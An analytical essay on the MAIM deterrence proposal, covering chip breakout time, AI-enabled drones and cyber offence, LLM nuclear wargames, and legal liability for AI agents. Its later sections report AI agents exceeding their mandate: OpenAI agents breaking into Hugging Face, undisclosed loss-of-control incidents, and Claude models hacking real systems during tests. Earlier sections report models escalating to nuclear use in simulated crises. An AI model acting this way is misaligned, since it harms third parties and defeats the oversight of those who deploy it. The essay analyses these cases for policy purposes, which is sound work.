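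Attacking a fab is a poor way to stop a recursion, because the chips already installed would keep running. To make much difference, a rival would have to attack months or years earlier, when the fab was still supplying ordinary customers and nobody had attempted a recursion. Under MAIM, rivals are supposed to tolerate that kind of growth in computing capacity. Israel faced a similar choice over nuclear latency in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor before Iraq had a bomb.

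Moving fabs from Taiwan to Arizona makes sabotage more likely to bring American retaliation, but it also weakens China's economic reason to leave them alone. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, but Chinese industry would lose much less if a fab in Arizona stopped working than if one in Taiwan did. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that retaliation is a good deterrent to large, obvious attacks but a weak one to attacks that a state expects to keep secret. Covert sabotage is therefore the greater danger to American fabs.

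### Lengthening breakout time

States could reserve most chips for serving customers and use built-in limits to prevent those chips from operating together in large groups. If a state locked four million of its five million chips this way, its breakout time for a large training run would rise from 29 days to 145, and businesses could still use all the chips.

However, locked chips could still run AI researchers, and a government might find a way to remove the locks. A country with its own fabs could also make some chips without locks, so inspectors would have to watch the fabs as well as the datacentres.

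A legal limit on training would be simpler. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these could reduce the computing a forbidden project needs. Training DeepSeek-V3 took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would prevent companies from training many useful new models. The ban would also give little warning unless inspectors controlled the chips, since one million H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 21 minutes.

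Governments could instead make chips harder to redirect. They could give up emergency powers over private datacentres, or place some of their chips abroad under joint control, so that no single government could reassign them. This would preserve most of the economic benefit. But armed forces want emergency access for ordinary wars, a government could take back its powers in a crisis, and companies would worry about foreign officials interrupting their business.

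Cheaper monitoring could recover some of the lost time. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile for almost 32 months instead of 19. Joint commitments to safety research extend the 19 months to about 25 by making cooperation more valuable. But Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, and exposing their secrets may harm AI laboratories more than the expense.

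Rivals could also learn to respond faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends speeding up government decisions, partly by using AI in policymaking. If a rival could respond in 25 days instead of 90, it could stop even the 29-day training run on five million chips. But it would have less time to check whether the suspicious datacentre was just serving customers.

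## AI-enabled weapons and drones under a deterrence regime

Armed forces will want some of a country's new chips. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend three military measures: a drone supply that China cannot cut off, AI in command and control, and AI in cyber offence. They consider drones indispensable because these are cheap, agile and lethal, and they expect AI hackers to be faster and cheaper than human ones.

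The danger of relying on Chinese parts became clear in October 2024, when Beijing imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold to Taiwan. Skydio lost its main source of batteries and had to limit customers to one battery per drone.

### Superweapons and ordinary weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues also list some of these tools as possible superweapons. Next-generation drones, electromagnetic pulse devices, and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure would give a state "subnuclear dominance", meaning it could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence.

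MAIM is meant to stop a bid for strategic monopoly, so a weapon that gives dominance only below the nuclear level should not justify sabotage. But Hendrycks and colleagues treat all destabilising superweapons as a matter for MAIM. An American general could take their chapter on military strength as advice to start a drone swarm project, which a Chinese general could then see as grounds for sabotage under MAIM.

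One way to reconcile the two passages is to note that maiming attacks target AI projects. A drone factory would therefore be safe, but a frontier AI project that might invent a new class of weapon would not. This distinction works for weapons that only a superintelligence could design. It works less well when a drone's main advantage is its software, because the team that writes the software is also running an AI project.

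The number of drones a state holds is a poor measure of the threat they pose, though a limit on it would be easy to state. A hundred thousand drones with a range of 15 kilometres cannot normally reach a rival's missile fields. In June 2025, however, Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack Russian air bases and hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. It hid the drones in lorries and drove them close to the bases, so a limit on range would not have prevented the attack either.

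Restricting what AI-enabled weapons may be used for fits the reasoning behind MAIM better, since rivals mainly fear weapons that could disarm or cripple them in a single attack. States could agree not to develop or practise attacks on each other's nuclear forces and warning systems, without restricting other drones. Some breaches would be visible, such as underwater drones that follow missile submarines, but others would exist only in software, and a rival might discover them too late.

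### Cyber offence as weapon and deterrent

Cyber offence is even harder to limit, because the same investment strengthens the armed forces and provides the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to expand their stock of cyberattacks on AI projects so that they need not resort to missiles. They add that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to recognise.

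Sabotage that can pass for an accident is less useful as a deterrent, because a developer who blames a failed training run on bad luck does not learn that a rival objects to the project. A state could instead announce what it can do, but if it gave details, its rival would fix the weakness they revealed.

AI can now carry out difficult cyberattacks alone, at least in simulations. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

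| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI uses this rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

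The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A frontier AI laboratory would have defenders, probably with capable AI of their own.

Even so, the low cost of attacks would make it hard to set a limit on the scale of cyber offence. At $168 each, attacks on 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million, roughly the price of one cruise missile. Attacks on real targets would cost more, but the difference between an ordinary cyber force and one that could cripple a country might be just how many copies of a model a state runs. Rivals would have to monitor that state's chips, which would be difficult.

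The results also suggest a problem for MAIM. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer models succeeded in every completed run. If attacks on real datacentres follow this pattern, a state with slightly older AI might have no effective cyber deterrent and would have to threaten missile strikes instead. States would then need to keep improving their AI to deter one another from improving it too far. Supporters of MAIM can reply that a good hacking model is well short of superintelligence, so states could keep their cyberweapons up to date without attempting an intelligence recursion.

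### Drones in service

The United States began a drone programme in July 2025 under Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, and the best performers win orders. The original plan was to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, with the price falling from $5,000 to $2,300 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, has since set a goal of more than 200,000 drones by 2027, with a final price of about $3,000 each. Testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee put the deadline at January 2028. Most of the drones would come in the last phase, for which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon could award just 3 vendors for biggest phase* reports a planned order of 150,000.

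Drone performance is improving faster than supply. In the first trial, only 24 per cent of the drones flew 10 kilometres. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that all 11 models tested at long distance in the second trial flew 15 kilometres. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

By late August, after the deadline had passed, the companies that won the first trial had delivered only 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order. In *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, Roblin (2026) thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and other parts that meet American rules against Chinese components. Ukraine and Russia build many millions of drones a year from cheap Chinese parts. The contrast supports Hendrycks and colleagues' advice on supply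 chains and shows how much the United States still has to do to follow it.

Roblin links Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the paper, to Perennial Autonomy, which ranked first for long-range attack drones in September and has a separate $500 million contract for drones and interceptors. The shortages suggest that the paper's advice is sound, but readers should know about the connection.

Much of the drone equipment American forces have received is defensive. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, received drones and counter-drone systems worth about $782 million. More than 24,000 of these systems were for stopping enemy drones, and about 1,300 were attack drones that destroy themselves on impact.

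Much larger programmes may follow. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $75 billion for drones and defences against them (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026). One office would receive $54.6 billion, more than 240 times its current budget. In June the Air Force ordered its first "drone wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted fighters, from Anduril and General Atomics. Six other companies are competing to write software for them (Novelly, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, 2026).

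Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he hopes to establish by October 2027. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that can adapt quickly, rather than any one type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). When jamming cut the radio link between drones and their pilots in that war, both sides adapted by guiding some drones through long fibre-optic cables and giving others software that could follow a target without a pilot. Jamming therefore pushes armed forces towards weapons that complete an attack without human control.

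China publishes much less about its programmes. Its military doctrine calls for "intelligentised" warfare, and its September 2025 parade included uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and ground robots. The parade did not show how many of these weapons work or are in service. But China's civilian drone industry could probably switch to military production faster than America's, which gives the United States a reason to build up even if China plans nothing unusual.

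### Human approval of attacks

As drones and software take over more of the fighting, Hendrycks and colleagues would require explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, but not necessarily for every minor engagement. They warn that approval can otherwise become a reflex, with an officer clicking "accept, accept, accept".

If software screens 2,000 radar contacts a day and wrongly marks one in 1,000 as hostile, it raises two false alarms a day. An alert officer who catches 95 per cent of them would approve a mistaken attack about once every ten days, while a tired officer who catches only half would approve one every day.

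Saving human attention for the gravest decisions would help, but a person or a system has to recognise which decisions those are. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that helps warn Moscow of incoming nuclear missiles. Targeting software might treat such a radar as an ordinary target, although an attack on it could make Russia fear a nuclear strike.

American policy on military AI now favours speed. In a January memorandum, the Department of War (2026) told its staff that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. The department wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their release. Its Agent Network project is to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and its Swarm Forge project brings combat units and technology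 companies together to test new ways of fighting with AI.

The memorandum does not discuss human approval of attacks. An older directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but under the memorandum, officials must align existing AI guidance with the new strategy.

It also requires new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to attack targets without human control. Pentagon officials replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate within the law. In late February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

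The Pentagon's objection has some merit, because a private company answers to its owners and not to voters. But the law does not say clearly how much control a person must have over an autonomous weapon, so a standard of "any lawful use" does little to settle how much is required. A supplier's restrictions would not reassure Beijing much, since the Pentagon can choose another supplier.

Agreements between governments have been just as vague. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's statement after the Shenzhen meeting extended human involvement to all military decisions that use AI, but that would include an officer who clicks "accept" without reviewing the AI's output.

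### Simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games to find out how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

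The table gives the percentage of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or other signals | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

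GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. This matters for MAIM because a state that expects its rival to complete an intelligence recursion also faces a deadline. Payne also found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, which is a bad sign for a strategy based on threats.

The results are weaker evidence about real governments. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. No people played the same games for comparison, and every game produced a winner, unlike most nuclear crises. Newer models might also behave differently.

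Payne summarises two 2024 studies that found similar tendencies in older models. Rivera and colleagues saw several models escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

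War games with human players suggest that uncrewed weapons can either calm or escalate a crisis. In a RAND game published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. But in games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security professionals responded with more restraint to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a piloted aircraft. President Trump showed similar restraint in June 2019, when he called off strikes on Iran after it shot down an American surveillance drone. Drones may therefore make a crisis safer if people have time to decide how to respond.

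Leaders might still see an advantage in giving up control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less power to stop them. A government that wanted its threats of sabotage to look certain could be tempted to automate those too.

### Flash wars

Hendrycks and colleagues fear a "flash war", in which a small mistake by AI leads to destructive reprisals before anyone can intervene. They compare it to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within 20 minutes.

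The crash began when an investment company used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the company's program sell even faster. Prices steadied only after an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

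Weapons could interact in a similar way. Suppose a defensive drone wrongly fires on a foreign patrol, the patrol's software calls in support, and the first side's software treats the support as an attack. The systems could start a battle that neither government wanted, even if each worked as designed. Under MAIM, software could start a similar exchange by misclassifying ordinary hacking as sabotage of an AI project.

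Some of the differences between war and trading are reassuring. Trading programs can buy and sell all day without asking anyone, but weapons would act that freely only if commanders gave them standing permission to fire. Ships and aircraft take time to arrive. Cyberattacks can be faster, but finding a way into a network still takes time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15 hours on Zero Energy is quick for a break-in but very slow compared with the flash crash. A state that had already broken in could strike much faster.

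A flash war would also be worse than a flash crash because no exchange can halt the fighting and nobody can reverse a missile strike, whereas the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the crash. States would have to build pauses into their weapons, for example by making drones withdraw after an unexpected clash until a person gives new orders. A hotline could then let one side explain that an attack was an accident, which the opponent in Payne's games had no reliable way of knowing.

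### Which military uses threaten nuclear forces

A mistake would be most dangerous if it made a nuclear power fear for its ability to retaliate. Most small drones cannot cause that fear, but some less visible uses of AI can.

| Military use | Threat to a rival's nuclear forces |
|---|---|
| Short-range attack drones | Slight, unless someone smuggles them close to bombers or radars |
| Defences against drones | None directly, since they cannot stop ballistic missiles |
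| Drone wingmen and long-range drones | Moderate, because they could reach airfields, radars and mobile launchers |
| Underwater drones | Serious if they can follow missile submarines |
| AI that analyses sensor data | Serious if it can find mobile launchers or submarines |
| Cyberattacks on AI datacentres | Slight, unless they spread to power or communications that nuclear forces use |
| Cyberattacks on nuclear command or warning systems | Serious, even if the attacker only wants to spy |

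Sensor analysis is the hardest of these to separate from ordinary military strength. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher that can travel at 50 kilometres an hour. If analysts need 30 minutes to find it in the picture, the launcher could by then be anywhere in an area of about 1,960 square kilometres. If AI finds it in five minutes, the area shrinks to about 55 square kilometres. An attacker would still need enough satellites and fast, accurate weapons, and would have to find nearly all the launchers at once.

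The same software could help an army find tanks, so ordinary improvements in command and control could alarm a nuclear rival. The rival could use the decoys and unpredictable movements that Fearon describes, and could also keep its missiles ready to fire at short notice. This would protect them from a first strike but leave less time to discover that a warning was false.

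## Legal duties for AI agents as a source of national strength

Most AI agents will work for civilians, and their mistakes are more likely to cause financial losses than wars. Hendrycks and colleagues want the law to specify how these agents must behave and who pays when they cause harm. They think a country can do this by extending laws written for people, and that clear rules would let more people use agents with confidence.

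### Three duties

Legal systems deter some of the worst acts and leave other behavior to custom and economic incentives. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat AI agents the same way, giving them three duties and letting companies decide everything else, such as how formal or funny an agent is.

| Duty | Whom it protects | What it requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | The public | Avoiding acts that could foreseeably cause legal harm, such as injury or theft | Offensive or controversial speech |
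| Not lying | Everyone the agent deals with | Never stating what the agent knows to be false | Declining to answer |
| Fiduciary duties | The person the agent serves | Loyalty, no conflicts of interest and keeping the person reasonably informed | Any style of service the person prefers |

An agent buying a used car could keep secret the highest price its client would pay, but it could not invent a lower offer from another dealer. It would also have to tell its client about a better car elsewhere, even if its developer earned a commission on this one.

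People may legally lie in most conversations, so the ban on lying would hold AI agents to a stricter standard than people. Hendrycks and colleagues think the ban would do little damage to free speech, and testers can check whether an AI lied more easily than whether a person did.

Many laws also depend on what someone intended, which lawyers call *mens rea*. It is unclear what intention means for software, so Hendrycks and colleagues would focus on preventing the forbidden act, the *actus reus*. This works for acts that are nearly always wrong, such as breaking into a hospital's network, but is harder to apply when guilt depends on what somebody knew. For example, an agent that unknowingly pays a forged invoice sends money to a criminal, just as a knowing accomplice would.

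*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who would treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions. A court could then ask whether a careful person would have noticed the forgery. Even that may not be enough, because some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale, according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026). For example, 100,000 agents booking tables and then cancelling could empty a city's restaurants.

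### How much care is reasonable

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide who should pay for a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. He reasoned that someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss and L is its size. Suppose a safeguard costs $40,000 and would prevent a 2 per cent chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so reasonable care requires the safeguard.

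Few safeguards remove a risk completely. If this one cut the chance to 0.5 per cent, it would prevent $75,000 of expected losses and still be worth buying. If it cut the chance only to 1.5 per cent, it would prevent $25,000, and a company could reasonably do without it.

The number of tasks matters just as much. If each task carries a one-in-a-million chance of the $5 million loss, the expected loss is $5 per task. An employee who does 2,000 tasks a year creates an expected loss of $10,000, while a group of agents that does a million creates an expected loss of $5 million. A safeguard that would be excessive for the employee could therefore be required for the agents.

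### Identifiers and insurance

When an unknown agent orders goods, the seller may not know who runs it or whom to sue if it doesn't pay. Hendrycks and colleagues propose giving each agent a unique identifier linked to a person or company. Agents would customarily refuse to trade with any agent without such a link. The company behind an agent would need human oversight, so nobody could hide behind a chain of companies run only by AI.

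*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a link to a legal identity with certificates about how the agent behaves. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that a fingerprint of the underlying model would not identify an agent, because all agents that run the same model share that fingerprint.

Other services would make it safer to deal with agents. Firewall companies would block dangerous actions, human reviewers would approve important ones, rating services would record how agents had behaved, and mediators would settle disputes. An agent could deposit collateral, which would go to the other party if the agent broke an agreement. Ratings may be the least reliable of these safeguards, since a developer can replace the model behind a well-rated agent overnight.

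Insurance could do more to improve safety. If an insurer adds 30 per cent to expected losses, covering the 2 per cent risk above costs $130,000 a year. A $40,000 safeguard that cuts the risk to 0.5 per cent lowers the premium to $32,500, saving the company $97,500 a year in premiums. However, insurers rely on customers having accidents at different times, and a flaw in one popular model could affect thousands of customers at once. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

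Agents would have no rights for the foreseeable future. Companies can copy an agent in seconds, so agents with votes or property could quickly outnumber people. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect certainty about AI consciousness soon, and they want to postpone granting rights because doing so would be very hard to reverse.

### Other legal designs

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring AI agents to obey the law in general, an approach they call "Law-Following AI". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that such agents would refuse illegal orders even when obeying would benefit the people they serve. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, already assumes that human agents will refuse such orders, so that employers cannot profit by having someone else break the law. The rule would cover more than the three duties, but an agent would have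 to work out which country's law applied and what to do when lawyers disagreed.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law mainly to identify problems, including agents that know more than their users, have too much discretion or serve someone else's interests. Employers handle these problems in human workers with pay, supervision and the threat of punishment, which may not work on software that acts at superhuman speed. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests using agency law to improve how developers train agents, which would give fiduciary duties some effect before anyone went to court.

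Fiduciary duties also come from the common law of English-speaking countries. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticises writing on AI agents for relying heavily on that tradition and neglecting other legal systems. China and most of Europe would have to express the same duties in their own legal terms.

Designs also differ in who bears the cost of an accident. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares lawsuits, immunity for companies that accept outside audits, and funds that pay victims without assigning blame.

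| Rule | Who bears the loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company if it was careless, otherwise the victim | Courts must decide what was reasonable |
| Strict liability | The company, even if it was careful | It may discourage useful work |
| Immunity in return for audits | The victim | Passing an audit may replace real care |
| No-fault compensation | Whoever pays into the fund | Companies have less reason to be careful |

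A company has good reason to buy the $40,000 safeguard under either negligence or strict liability. Once it has done so, victims bear the remaining $25,000 of expected losses under negligence. Under strict liability, the company pays for those losses too, so it has a reason to use fewer agents where the remaining risk outweighs the benefit.

### The law in December 2026

In the United States, ordinary state law already covers much of what agents do. Nearly every state has a statute that lets software make binding contracts without human review. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT relies on negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

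Congress is considering whether to replace some of these state rules. The draft Great American AI Act would make large developers publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). It would also override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan later drafted a separate bill to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

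A Senate plan comes closer to the duty of reasonable care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty to design the most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and federal law would override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

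Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley planned to hold developers responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. More bills are likely after the Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

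Federal standards for agents are voluntary so far. NIST began an initiative in February 2026 that covers agents' security and identity. At the White House in September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

A new European Union product liability law will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Companies cannot claim under it, so it would not help a business whose network an agent had damaged. The European Commission has dropped a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier. The EU's AI Act regulates developers, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

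China regulates AI mainly through rules for particular services, including rules that hold providers responsible for the content their public chatbots generate. Its Civil Code governs compensation for harm. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim by a man after a chatbot gave him false information about a university and promised to compensate him if it was wrong. The court held that the chatbot was not a legal person and that its promise did not bind the company providing it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal took a different view and made Air Canada pay a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misled about a discount.

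### Who would pay for the 2026 break-ins

The proposed duties would have faced a serious test in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. KQED points out that OpenAI had told its models to hack targets in a test, but nobody had told them to break into another company. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they accessed five customer datasets.

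OpenAI would probably be liable under the proposed duties if it could have foreseen the attack. It had developed the models and run the test, so it could not blame a careless customer. The agents had committed a forbidden act, and nobody would need to prove intent. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that intent could be an obstacle under existing criminal law, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

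California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. Whether OpenAI took reasonable care in July depends largely on how many of these incidents it already knew about. If it knew of several earlier escapes, it would be hard to deny that P was high.

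OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a weak defence under the duty of care because a precaution can be necessary even if a whole industry neglects it, as Learned Hand held in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios.

Bonta's case does not depend on any new law for agents. He accuses OpenAI of unfair and deceptive business practices and of creating a public nuisance, and wants a court to order changes and make it give up any profits from those practices. He also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted every customer OpenAI misled, so the penalties are a poor guide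 to what carelessness costs. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more.

Other incidents would be harder to judge. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Whoever set up the test would be responsible for the faulty connection, but the models had also ignored signs that the systems were real. If one company had supplied the model and another had run the test, a court might divide the cost between them.

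Identifiers might not have helped Hugging Face during the attack, since intruders using stolen credentials have no reason to identify themselves. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had no standard way to use the traffic to trace the agents to OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The paper proposes a procedure that would let victims do this without requiring agents to reveal their operators all the time.

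### Whether agent law strengthens a country

The incident also shows how accidents can slow a country's AI development. In August OpenAI said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Suppose a safety law slows development by 5 per cent, a loss of 2.6 weeks a year. The law saves that much time on average if it prevents a 20 per cent yearly chance of an accident that stops work for 13 weeks.

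Clear liability could also encourage investment. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill, would let people bring product liability claims over AI systems. According to the bill's findings, as given by congress.wiki, this would give developers enough certainty to keep innovating. The bill also covers the registration of foreign AI providers, so Chinese companies that sell in America might face similar claims, though it would not raise their costs in China.

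Critics expect such laws to delay useful products. Reason (2025) argues that this bill and another by Hawley would make companies spend more time and money on safety before release. Small developers might suffer most, because they cannot spread the cost of lawyers and audits over as many customers.

Evidence from other industries suggests that liability can help or hurt an industry. The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that moderate liability costs encouraged American manufacturers to do more research on their products, while very high costs discouraged it. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that companies patented fewer medical devices after American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. But American production of small aircraft fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed much of the decline on lawsuits.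 Cessna resumed making small piston aircraft after Congress barred most claims over old planes. Predictable, limited liability therefore seems better for industry than no liability or unlimited liability, though none of this evidence concerns AI.

The claim that people will not adopt agents without such laws has less support. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless they could be made safe, and notes that this has not happened. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, fewer than half of respondents were willing to trust AI, but two-thirds already used it regularly. Trust may matter more for tasks such as moving money or treating patients, where mistakes can do serious harm and companies can still wait to adopt agents.

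### Agent law and the race

The law of AI agents does not directly threaten other countries, so it fits the doubly stable world in Jervis's grid. Common identifiers for AI agents could also help the United States and China trace an agent from one country that caused an incident in the other.

Legal duties for AI agents could indirectly shorten breakout time by leading companies to acquire more chips, even though the duties are meant only to make commerce safer. If clear rules led companies to run twice as many agents, they would need about twice as many chips for them, unless the agents became more efficient.

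Governments would probably exempt the AI agents they use for military hacking and spying from these duties. A hacking agent cannot avoid unauthorised access, and an agent that spies on a rival's AI project may have to lie. The duties would therefore do little to reassure rivals about the agents they fear most, although they could still protect rivals from accidents at private companies.

Liability is also too weak to prevent a disaster whose damage exceeds the worth of the company that causes it. Suppose an intelligence recursion has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The Hand formula would justify spending up to $10 billion to remove the risk. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Insurance would not cover the difference unless insurers could pay for the full damage. To prevent such a recursion, a government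 would have to forbid or limit it directly.

Fear of losing the race makes even modest laws harder to pass. At the September hearing on rogue agents, Senator Joni Ernst acknowledged people's fears about AI but said America must keep innovating to avoid falling behind China. Hawley argued that companies should pay for what their agents do. Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose legal duties for AI agents, also want America to keep its lead, and opponents can use that aim to argue against the duties. The duties would be easier to defend if China adopted similar ones, but American companies would benefit from fewer accidents even if China did not.
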